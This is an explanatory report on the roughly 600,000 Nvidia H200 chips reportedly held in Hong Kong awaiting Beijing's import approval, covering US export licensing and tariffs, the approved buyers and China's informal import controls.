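# The 600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Held in Hong Kong Awaiting Beijing's Import Approval

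## What was reported, and the background to it

On 5 November 2026 the news agency Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports into the mainland. The H200 is a processor for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The US government had spent three years keeping Nvidia's strongest AI chips out of China, but in December 2025 it began to license sales of the H200 to selected Chinese companies. By late 2026 Chinese companies wanted the chips and Washington was willing to allow the sales, but the companies still needed Beijing's approval. Twelve days after the Reuters report, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping such chips to China.

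### The claims and who made them

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reproduces the full Reuters article. Everything new in it comes from anonymous sources. Two people gave the figure of about 600,000 chips, which no outlet had published before. Three people said China had let some of the chips in during recent months, and one of them said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Three people also described small quantities moving through intermediaries and indirect routes, without saying how many. Reuters' sources agreed that Beijing had not yet approved large-volume imports.

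Reuters did not say how far these groups overlap. The two people who gave the 600,000 figure may be among the three who spoke of chips getting in, and the same three may have described the indirect routes. The four claims therefore come from between three and eight people.

Nobody has confirmed any of it on the record. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Neither did the Hong Kong government, Nvidia, or four Chinese companies that use AI chips on a large scale: Alibaba, Tencent, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and the AI developer DeepSeek.

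The article's claim that companies received 10,000 chips each is its most thinly sourced, but it has the best support from other reports. On 18 August the Financial Times had reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other Chinese firms could soon get similar shipments. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters piece carried by Deccan Chronicle, summarises that story. The Financial Times and Reuters may have spoken to the same people. It is also unclear whether the chips reached the mainland. Reuters understood the Financial Times to mean that they had, but The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* says they may not have. Even if ten companies had each received 10,000 chips, the total would be only a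 sixth of the 600,000 held in Hong Kong.

The 600,000 figure rests on a single Reuters report. Within a day, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) and *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, had repeated the figure, but both took it from Reuters and add no evidence. The sourcing has also become less clear with repetition. The original Reuters article attributed the figure of 10,000 chips per company to one person, but a Reuters story of 18 November, available as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), attributed it to "people familiar with the matter".

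### What an H200 is

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most of the work in a modern AI model is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Few of those multiplications depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units finishes them far sooner than an ordinary processor, which handles a few at a time. Nvidia's AI chips grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company first sold to draw video game images, a task that needs much the same arithmetic. Data centre operators install the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and connect many servers for the largest jobs.

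Those jobs are of two kinds, training and inference. Training builds a model by processing an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its predictions. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a slow chip or connection holds up the rest. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time a user asks a chatbot a question. A single answer takes little computing, but a popular service produces a great many, and the operator can spread the work over separate groups of weaker chips.

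In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could receive permission to buy limited quantities of the H200 for training. For inference, the officials wanted companies to prioritize processors from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and Rubin. When President Donald Trump opened the way for H200 sales, he wrote that Nvidia's American customers were already moving to Blackwell "and soon, Rubin, neither of which are part of this deal", as quoted in ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. The chip was already a generation old at that point, and another year has passed since. It is still strong compared with what else Chinese companies can buy. Reuters wrote in November 2026 that Chinese alternatives had yet to match its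 capabilities, and that it was particularly useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software.

Nvidia designs the H200, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan. Chips for licensed Chinese buyers then go to the United States, where a laboratory tests samples from each batch and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, before they go back across the Pacific. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs system, so chips can land there without entering the mainland. The stock has stopped at the customs border between the two.

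### US policy before the stock

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for Chinese customers, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and applies export controls, extended the rules to those chips (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Exporters could apply for a licence to sell the H200 to China in this period, although news reports usually describe it as banned. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune,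 2025). In January BIS issued a rule replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). By May, Reuters reported, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### What Reuters did not establish

Reuters did not report who owns the chips. They could belong to Nvidia, to a distributor or server maker, or to Chinese companies that have bought them but cannot bring them into mainland China. The Financial Times' August story suggests that Chinese companies own at least some of them, because it said Chinese regulators had told companies they could ship their processors to Hong Kong. Whoever owns the chips would take the loss if Beijing never approves their import.

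The chips' location within Hong Kong is also unclear. Reuters described them as stored and awaiting shipment, which suggests that nobody was using them, but it named no warehouse, freight company or data centre.

The largest gap concerns the 600,000 figure. Reuters did not explain how its two sources knew it. They may have seen shipping records, added up orders, or heard it from someone else, possibly the same person. It is a round number with no breakdown by company and no date for the count.

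On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the export licences that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the records cover 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, but adds that it was not clear how many had reached China. As a rough check, a stock of 600,000 H200s fits within that total, though it would make up more than two thirds of it.

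Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. If Kessler and Reuters' sources were both right, almost the whole stock arrived in the next 16 weeks, at more than 5,000 chips a day.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended 25 October, which covers most of those 16 weeks. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. One of Reuters' sources said an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Even the earlier price works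 out to nearly ten times $4,000 per chip, and the server's other parts do not account for a gap that large.

The figures may differ because Nvidia has not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, for instance because it still owns the chips or because the buyers have not formally accepted them. Some chips may also have reached Hong Kong outside the licensed trade. Or 600,000 may be too high, perhaps because it includes chips that companies had ordered but that had not arrived. The figure is best read as a report from two people that a very large number of H200s was waiting in Hong Kong, though the exact number is uncertain.

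### Timeline

- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China.
- 13 January 2026: BIS issues its case-by-case licensing rule, which takes effect two days later.
- 14 January 2026: Trump imposes the 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and similar chips.
- Mid-January 2026: Chinese authorities tell customs agents to keep the H200 out, according to GMT Eight's *China Blocks Arrival of Newly Approved Nvidia Chips H200* (2026).
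- Later in January 2026: China approves a first batch for import, Reuters reports.
- 24 February 2026: A Commerce Department official tells a House committee that Nvidia has yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- May 2026: Reuters reports that the United States has cleared ten Chinese companies to buy.
- July 2026: The Information reports that Beijing may approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.
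- 14 July 2026: Kessler tells Congress that very few H200s have reached the mainland or Hong Kong.
- 18 August 2026: The Financial Times reports deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent.
- 5 November 2026: Reuters reports the stock of about 600,000 in Hong Kong.
- 12 November 2026: House Speaker Mike Johnson sees growing consensus in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In the same week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns over an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy.
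- 17 November 2026: Kress says that Nvidia no longer ships licensed Hopper products to China.
- 19 November 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee releases the licence records.
- 1 December 2026: Two House committees interview Huang, two days before his scheduled appearance at the Senate Banking Committee, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).
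- 3 December 2026: Senator Tim Scott agrees to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). They would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

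## How the United States licenses and taxes H200 sales to China

To sell an H200 to a company in China, Nvidia needs an export licence from BIS that covers the buyer, and it must first bring the chip into the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff. Both measures took effect on 15 January 2026. In 2025, the US government had tried to license sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, and take a share of the revenue, but this led to almost no sales.

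### The H20 episode of 2025

The H20 was one of the slower chips Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. In April 2025 the company said it would need a licence anyway (Gordon, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*, 2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and supply orders it no longer expected to use. The Trump administration reversed its decision in July, and in early August an official said the Commerce Department had begun to issue licences (Reuters, *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, 2025).

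Trump wanted 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on 27 August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a stock exchange filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

Kress also said that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. Nvidia reported about $50 million, one per cent of that. By then Chinese officials were urging companies to stop buying the chip. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, they reasoned that the H20 was too small an improvement on domestic chips to justify relying on an American supplier. The site described the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, so that objection would be much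 harder to make against the H200.

When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25%, according to his post as reproduced by ArcaMax. This time his administration wrote both the licensing policy and the charge into formal legal texts.

### From presumed denial to case-by-case review

Exporters still need a licence to send H200s to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications that meet its conditions. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, the Bureau and the other agencies involved decide each application on its own records, and can still refuse it. The presumption of denial still applies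 if an application includes neither the required certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export.

Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Two performance limits decide which chips qualify. The first requires a total processing performance below 21,000. BIS uses this score to compare chips. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplying by length makes the scores comparable, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800.

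The second limit requires a chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between its processor and its memory, to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters because AI models are large, and even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. The table compares three chips with the limits, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Qualifies for case-by-case review |
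|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The AMD chip falls just under the processing limit. BIS names it in the rule as an example of a qualifying product and probably set that limit with the chip in mind. The B200 far exceeds both limits.

The new policy also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. According to the law firm Covington (2026), BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for the same chips if they are exported from another country, re-exported, or transferred within China. Nvidia therefore cannot have TSMC send H200s straight from Taiwan to a Chinese customer under the easier policy.

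The restriction on transfers affects the stock in Hong Kong. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so moving a chip from there to the mainland is not in itself a new export. But a company that could not get Beijing's approval to import its H200s would have to apply to BIS for permission to transfer them to another Chinese company, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

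A Chinese company also cannot avoid the policy by putting the chips in a data centre in a third country. The rule keeps the presumption of denial for companies with headquarters or a parent in China, even where the user is elsewhere. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department clarified on 31 May that the licence requirement applied to such companies anywhere in the world.

### What the exporter has to certify

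A chip that meets the performance limits qualifies for review only if the exporter also certifies certain facts about supply, testing and the buyer.

The first group of conditions is meant to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. It counts shipments from the day the model first shipped to US customers until the date of the application. For the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong to meet this limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million to American customers.

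Counting sales from launch helps Nvidia, because H200s that American companies bought years ago still add to the allowance for China. But the allowance grows only when American companies buy more H200s, and they have been moving to Blackwell. Because the cap is half of American sales, a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero.

Nvidia must also show that the exports will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, including newer models. Production for China must not take manufacturing capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions could be hard to meet when chips are scarce, but that depends largely on how strictly BIS applies them, since the applicant supplies the supporting data. BIS commits in the rule to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

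An independent laboratory must then check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. It can test a sample of each batch, as long as it chooses the sample itself. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for exporters using that laboratory until they find another.

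The rule requires the laboratory to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connections to other hardware, to make sure that they are no more powerful than the licence allows. The BIS press release described the test as verifying "performance and security", but a laboratory could confirm all of these specifications without looking for the hidden vulnerabilities that, as Reuters reported in May, worried officials in Beijing.

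The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips and for what. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, because many buyers run cloud services, which rent out computing power over a network. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

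BIS extended these conditions to AI models trained on the chips. A cloud provider needs BIS's agreement to transfer a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to a user not disclosed in the licence application. It also may not give barred military users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

BIS will find these last promises the hardest to check. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's speed, but to learn who is using the chip a year later in Shenzhen, BIS depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells Nvidia and Nvidia passes on.

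### The tariff and the route through the United States

The tariff and the licensing rule, which the law firm Morgan Lewis described as parallel measures in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), depend on each other in practice. The licensing rule requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States, where they are subject to the tariff on arrival.

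Trump's tariff proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump's stated concern was that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. He wrote that a tariff on certain advanced chips would encourage companies to make more of them at home. The proclamation's main text does not mention China.

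The tariff does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies, or consumer and industrial products outside data centres. The Commerce Secretary can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain. An importer who plans to use an H200 in the United States will therefore rarely pay the tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* summarised the measure as a charge on a narrow set of chips "not intended for use in the United States". Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X among them. The licensing rule for China requires exporters to send such chips through the United States first, which few would otherwise have reason to do.

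The proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff. Drawback is a refund of most of the duty on imported goods, which US customs normally pays if the importer later exports them. Otherwise, Nvidia could have paid the tariff on an H200, exported the chip to China and claimed most of the money back.

The testing requirement may also prevent companies from avoiding the duty by using a foreign trade zone, an area inside the United States that customs law treats as outside its customs territory. Companies usually owe no duty on goods that go abroad from such a zone. But BIS requires testing to take place within the customs territory, so at least the sampled chips would have to leave the zone.

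Reuters reported on 14 May that US law does not let the government impose a fee directly on exports, and that people familiar with the arrangement described the stop in the United States mainly as a way around this. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the BIS rule forbids charging applicants for licences. Section 232 provides an established basis for a tariff on imports. The tariff also avoids the problem Nvidia raised about the H20, because the company now owes a published duty instead of facing an informal request for a share of its revenue.

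Customs charges the 25 per cent duty on the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese buyer eventually pays. News reports often describe it, a little inaccurately, as 25 per cent of sales. If the import value equalled the sale price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October would have produced about $600 million in duty. A lower declared value would have produced less. The importer initially pays the duty, but Nvidia and its customers could share the cost through the price.

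### The approved buyers

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares shipment of 82,000 AI GPUs to China* relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia planned to deliver up to 80,000 H200s from existing stock in mid-February 2026, before the Lunar New Year. But three people told Reuters that no H200s had reached the ten or so approved buyers by mid-May.

The companies included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. They could buy from Nvidia or through approved distributors, including the computer maker Lenovo and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Only Lenovo confirmed its role on the record, saying it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's licence.

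Official licence records from November show requests for 3.4 million chips for China from December 2025 to May 2026, about four times the number that BIS approved, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

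J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) deserves caution because it comes from an automated local news site. It dates the BIS summary to 11 May and reports that the approved licences were marked "Approved, not shipped", which agrees with what Reuters' sources said three days later. It also describes an application by Nvidia, dated 19 December 2025, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. If that is right, BIS approved about a third of what Nvidia had requested for Tencent.

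All four companies for which figures are given are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being listed does not in itself disqualify them, because the BIS rule excludes "military end users" as the export regulations define them and does not refer to the Pentagon list. Chris McGuire, a former US official who opposes the sales, told Reuters that the approvals raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The department replied that its rule imposed significant additional security requirements on applicants.

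The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals. This does not show that BIS approved any application improperly, but it matters because the policy relies so much on officials' judgement of each case.

### The limit per buyer

Reports disagree on how many chips each company could buy. In early March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that a limit of 75,000 was under discussion and that AMD's MI325 chips would count towards it. In May, two of Reuters' sources said the licence terms allowed each customer up to 75,000. But in August the Financial Times, as summarised by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reported that Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000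 each. The Next Web noted the conflict and found no record of an increase.

The licence records partly support the lower figure. Alibaba's approval is for exactly 75,000 chips, and Tencent's is for twice that. J News Network describes the Tencent figure as covering the company and its subsidiaries, so the limit may have applied to each legal entity rather than to the whole group. Or BIS may have approved the same 75,000 chips twice, once for direct sale and once for sale through a distributor, in which case the total of 879,868 would overstate how many chips could go to China.

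The total is harder to explain. The four companies with published figures account for 272,000 approved chips, which leaves about 608,000. If there were exactly ten buyers, the other six would have averaged about 101,000 each. That average is close to the Financial Times' number, but Reuters said only that there were "around 10" buyers. With thirteen, a limit of 75,000 each would be enough to account for everything except Tencent's double share.

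The 75,000 limit is therefore better supported for the licences issued by May. Washington may have raised it to 100,000 over the summer, after the period the records cover, but only the Financial Times has reported the higher number. Ten buyers could take 750,000 chips in total at 75,000 each, or one million at 100,000 each. The reported stock in Hong Kong would use up four fifths of the lower total or three fifths of the higher one.

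## How Beijing decides which Nvidia chips may enter

A US export licence lets Nvidia send H200s to a Chinese company, but the company also needs Beijing's approval to bring them into the mainland. Nobody has reported a published Chinese rule on which Nvidia chips may enter, or how many. Officials give companies and customs agents their instructions in private. In mid-January 2026 they imposed a near ban, two weeks later they approved more than 400,000 chips, and in July they planned to allow perhaps fewer than 200,000. By November, according to anonymous sources, only tens of thousands had arrived.

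### Who decides, and how companies find out

At least four government bodies take part in the decision. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology have overseen AI chip purchases since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. The Ministry of Commerce also takes part in approvals, and the General Administration of Customs controls what crosses the border.

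At the end of January, Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* cited two people who said the industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by four companies but would attach conditions later. One of them said the NDRC was deciding those conditions. By August the NDRC seemed to have a larger role. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* said every purchase needed its case-by-case approval, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* said the same of orders for servers. The NDRC may have taken over the decision during the year, or its conditions may have been the real obstacle from the start.

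From these accounts, a purchase appears to go through four steps. The company tells officials how many chips it wants and why, the ministries approve or refuse the purchase, the NDRC sets conditions, and customs lets the chips in. A company can therefore have approval but no chips, as several did for months.

Officials mostly give their instructions through what Chinese businesses call window guidance, a banking term for a central bank's unofficial instructions to lenders. Such guidance has no published text, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill usually follow it. In 2025, officials used it against the H20 by sending a range of companies notices discouraging its use, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026, they summoned companies to meetings about the H200 and told them to buy the chips only when "necessary",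 without saying what would count. Kachwala, summarizing The Information's reporting for Reuters, described the instruction as "deliberately vague".

No official has explained why so little of this is public, but informal guidance has clear advantages for an undecided government. Officials can change it without repealing a rule. A company that does not know what "necessary" means will probably request less than it could have got. A published limit would also be easier for Washington to challenge, because World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit import bans and quotas, with an exception for national security.

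Chinese diplomats have also said little about the approvals. In March, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, asked whether Beijing had approved sales, said they were "not aware of the specifics" and referred reporters to "the competent authorities". In July, the embassy said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

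### January 2026: a block, then an approval

On 10 December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, the NDRC and the industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they would want, Tom's Hardware wrote, citing The Information. Officials were considering limiting how much Nvidia hardware a company could buy in proportion to its existing and planned purchases of domestic chips, and keeping the H200 out of sensitive industries such as finance and energy.

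That month, Reuters' sources said Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. In early January, officials asked companies to suspend their purchase plans while the government settled the terms, according to The Information.

On 13 January, the day BIS issued its new licensing rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. In the same week, customs authorities told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that H200s could not enter China. Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* cites three people for each instruction, two of whom described both. One said the wording was "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban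 was formal or temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders. The exceptions under discussion were narrow, such as university research laboratories.

Two weeks later Beijing appeared to have reversed itself. Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and that other companies were waiting for the next round of approvals. Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent* also quoted a fifth person, who said the terms were so restrictive that customers were not yet placing orders. Within two days Reuters reported that DeepSeek had approval too, but did not say for how many chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that his company had heard nothing about the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

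The two decisions can be reconciled, because an instruction to buy only when necessary leaves room for exceptions, and Beijing made them for the companies with the greatest need. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, described a policy of letting a few important AI developers have the H200 while steering smaller companies towards domestic chips. Still, 400,000 chips is a very large exception to make two weeks after a near ban, and nobody has explained what changed.

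### Approvals without deliveries, February to May

The January approvals led to no reported deliveries. A US official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. But at a press conference on 17 March, Huang said that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China", had received orders and was restarting production of the chip. One source told Reuters that the licences included approvals from Beijing. Another source, at a Chinese company, knew that Nvidia had said customers could now order, but not whether the government had given its final approval.

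On 22 April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. He said Beijing was withholding permission to keep investment in China's domestic industry (Reuters, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*). On 5 May Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wrote to ask Lutnick how this fit with Huang's remarks (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). Huang and Lutnick could both have been right, because Huang was talking about licences and orders, and Lutnick about completed sales.

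By mid-May, still no H200s had been delivered. One Reuters source said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and another said pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them closely. That month, Kress told investors that the H200 had earned Nvidia nothing in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would let any in.

Lutnick's account leaves out Washington's part in the delay. In February the US government had licensed only "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers, according to a Nvidia filing quoted by Freifeld and colleagues. MERICS mentioned reports that extra American security reviews were holding up exports. The person who told Reuters that companies had pulled back because of guidance from Beijing also attributed the shift partly to changes on the US side, but could not say what had changed. The lack of deliveries before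 May is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing wanted. The small number of chips that arrived afterwards is stronger evidence, because around ten companies had US clearance by then.

### The July terms

On 8 July The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that China planned to let some of its largest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in the weeks before that permission might come soon. The officials had not settled on a number, but the total could be below 200,000. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, a South China Morning Post article, had her own source for the plan. This is one of the few points in this history for which a second news outlet claimed separate sourcing, though both outlets may have spoken to the same person.

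The Information wrote that Beijing had not yet given companies permission to buy, which seems to contradict Reuters' reports from January and March. *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*, a Reuters summary of the story, repeated the March report of an approval but also said officials had "withheld approval so far". Most likely, the January approvals were only preliminary, as Reuters described them in March, and stalled when the conditions remained unsettled.

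Beijing may have accepted the companies' requests in principle in January and cut them by at least half in July. The Information said that 200,000 chips would be less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. If the final total came close to 200,000, the companies must have requested more than 400,000, which is about the number Reuters had reported as approved in January. The match could be a coincidence, since Reuters' figure covered Tencent and not DeepSeek, while The Information named DeepSeek and not Tencent.

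*Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), a summary by the research firm Trivium China, lists the conditions. Companies could use the H200s only for training, and would use Chinese processors for inference. They could process only "public data, not sensitive data such as Chinese customer information". They also had to tell officials how many chips they needed and why. According to Feng, they had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do.

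Beijing's distinction between training and inference roughly matches what domestic chips can do. Reuters described the H200 as far more efficient for large-scale training than processors such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The gap matters less for inference, and several large Chinese companies, including the search company Baidu, already made their own inference chips.

Enforcing the line between training and inference would be difficult. Nothing in the hardware stops a company from using an H200 to answer customers' questions once a training run ends. The two activities also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it based on their quality. Producing those answers is inference, even though its purpose is training. None of the reports describes how officials would check what the chips are used for.

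The limit on numbers may instead be the main restriction on how companies use H200s, because a company with barely enough for its training runs has few to spare for anything else. A total of 200,000 would be less than a quarter of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had licensed for Chinese companies, and a tenth of the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

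Kessler said a "trivial" quantity had shipped by mid-July but gave no number. Deliveries had picked up by August, though the Financial Times wrote that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The table compares Beijing's reported approvals with reported arrivals at each point.

| Date in 2026 | Approved by Beijing on paper | Delivered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
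| 14 January | None, except "necessary" purchases | None reported | Reuters |
| 28–30 January | More than 400,000 for three companies, plus an unknown number for DeepSeek | None reported | Reuters |
| 17 March | An unknown number for "many" customers | None reported | Freifeld and colleagues |
| 14 May | No new figure | None | Reuters |
| 8 July | Possibly fewer than 200,000, not yet final | No figure | The Information |
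| 14 July | No new figure | "Very few", counting Hong Kong | Quaggin |
| 18 August | No new figure | About 20,000 | Reuters, from the Financial Times |
| Early November | No large-scale approval | About 10,000 at each of several companies | AsiaOne |

The 20,000 chips that had arrived by August were 5% of the January figure and 10% of the most that Beijing's reduced July plan was likely to allow. If "several companies" in November meant five, deliveries had reached about 50,000, still only a quarter of the July maximum.

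Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold more than that. Its licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, which would be about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each, the price Reuters' sources gave in December 2025. The price may have changed since then, and some of the chips may have gone no further than Hong Kong. But the estimate is a reason to treat the press reports of deliveries as a minimum.

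### Possible reasons for the limits

The most common explanation is that Beijing wants to protect demand for domestic chips. Lutnick gave this explanation publicly, as did The Information's sources in private. Much of what Chinese officials did is consistent with it. They considered tying Nvidia purchases to purchases of Chinese chips, asked companies to justify not buying a Chinese chip, and planned to reserve inference for domestic suppliers.

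The timing also fits, because officials became more willing to allow imports as the shortage of AI chips grew, and imports do less harm to domestic chipmakers when those companies cannot meet demand. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in the near term. In an interview cited by MERICS, Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure. His remark carries some weight because the association represents the industry that an import limit would protect.

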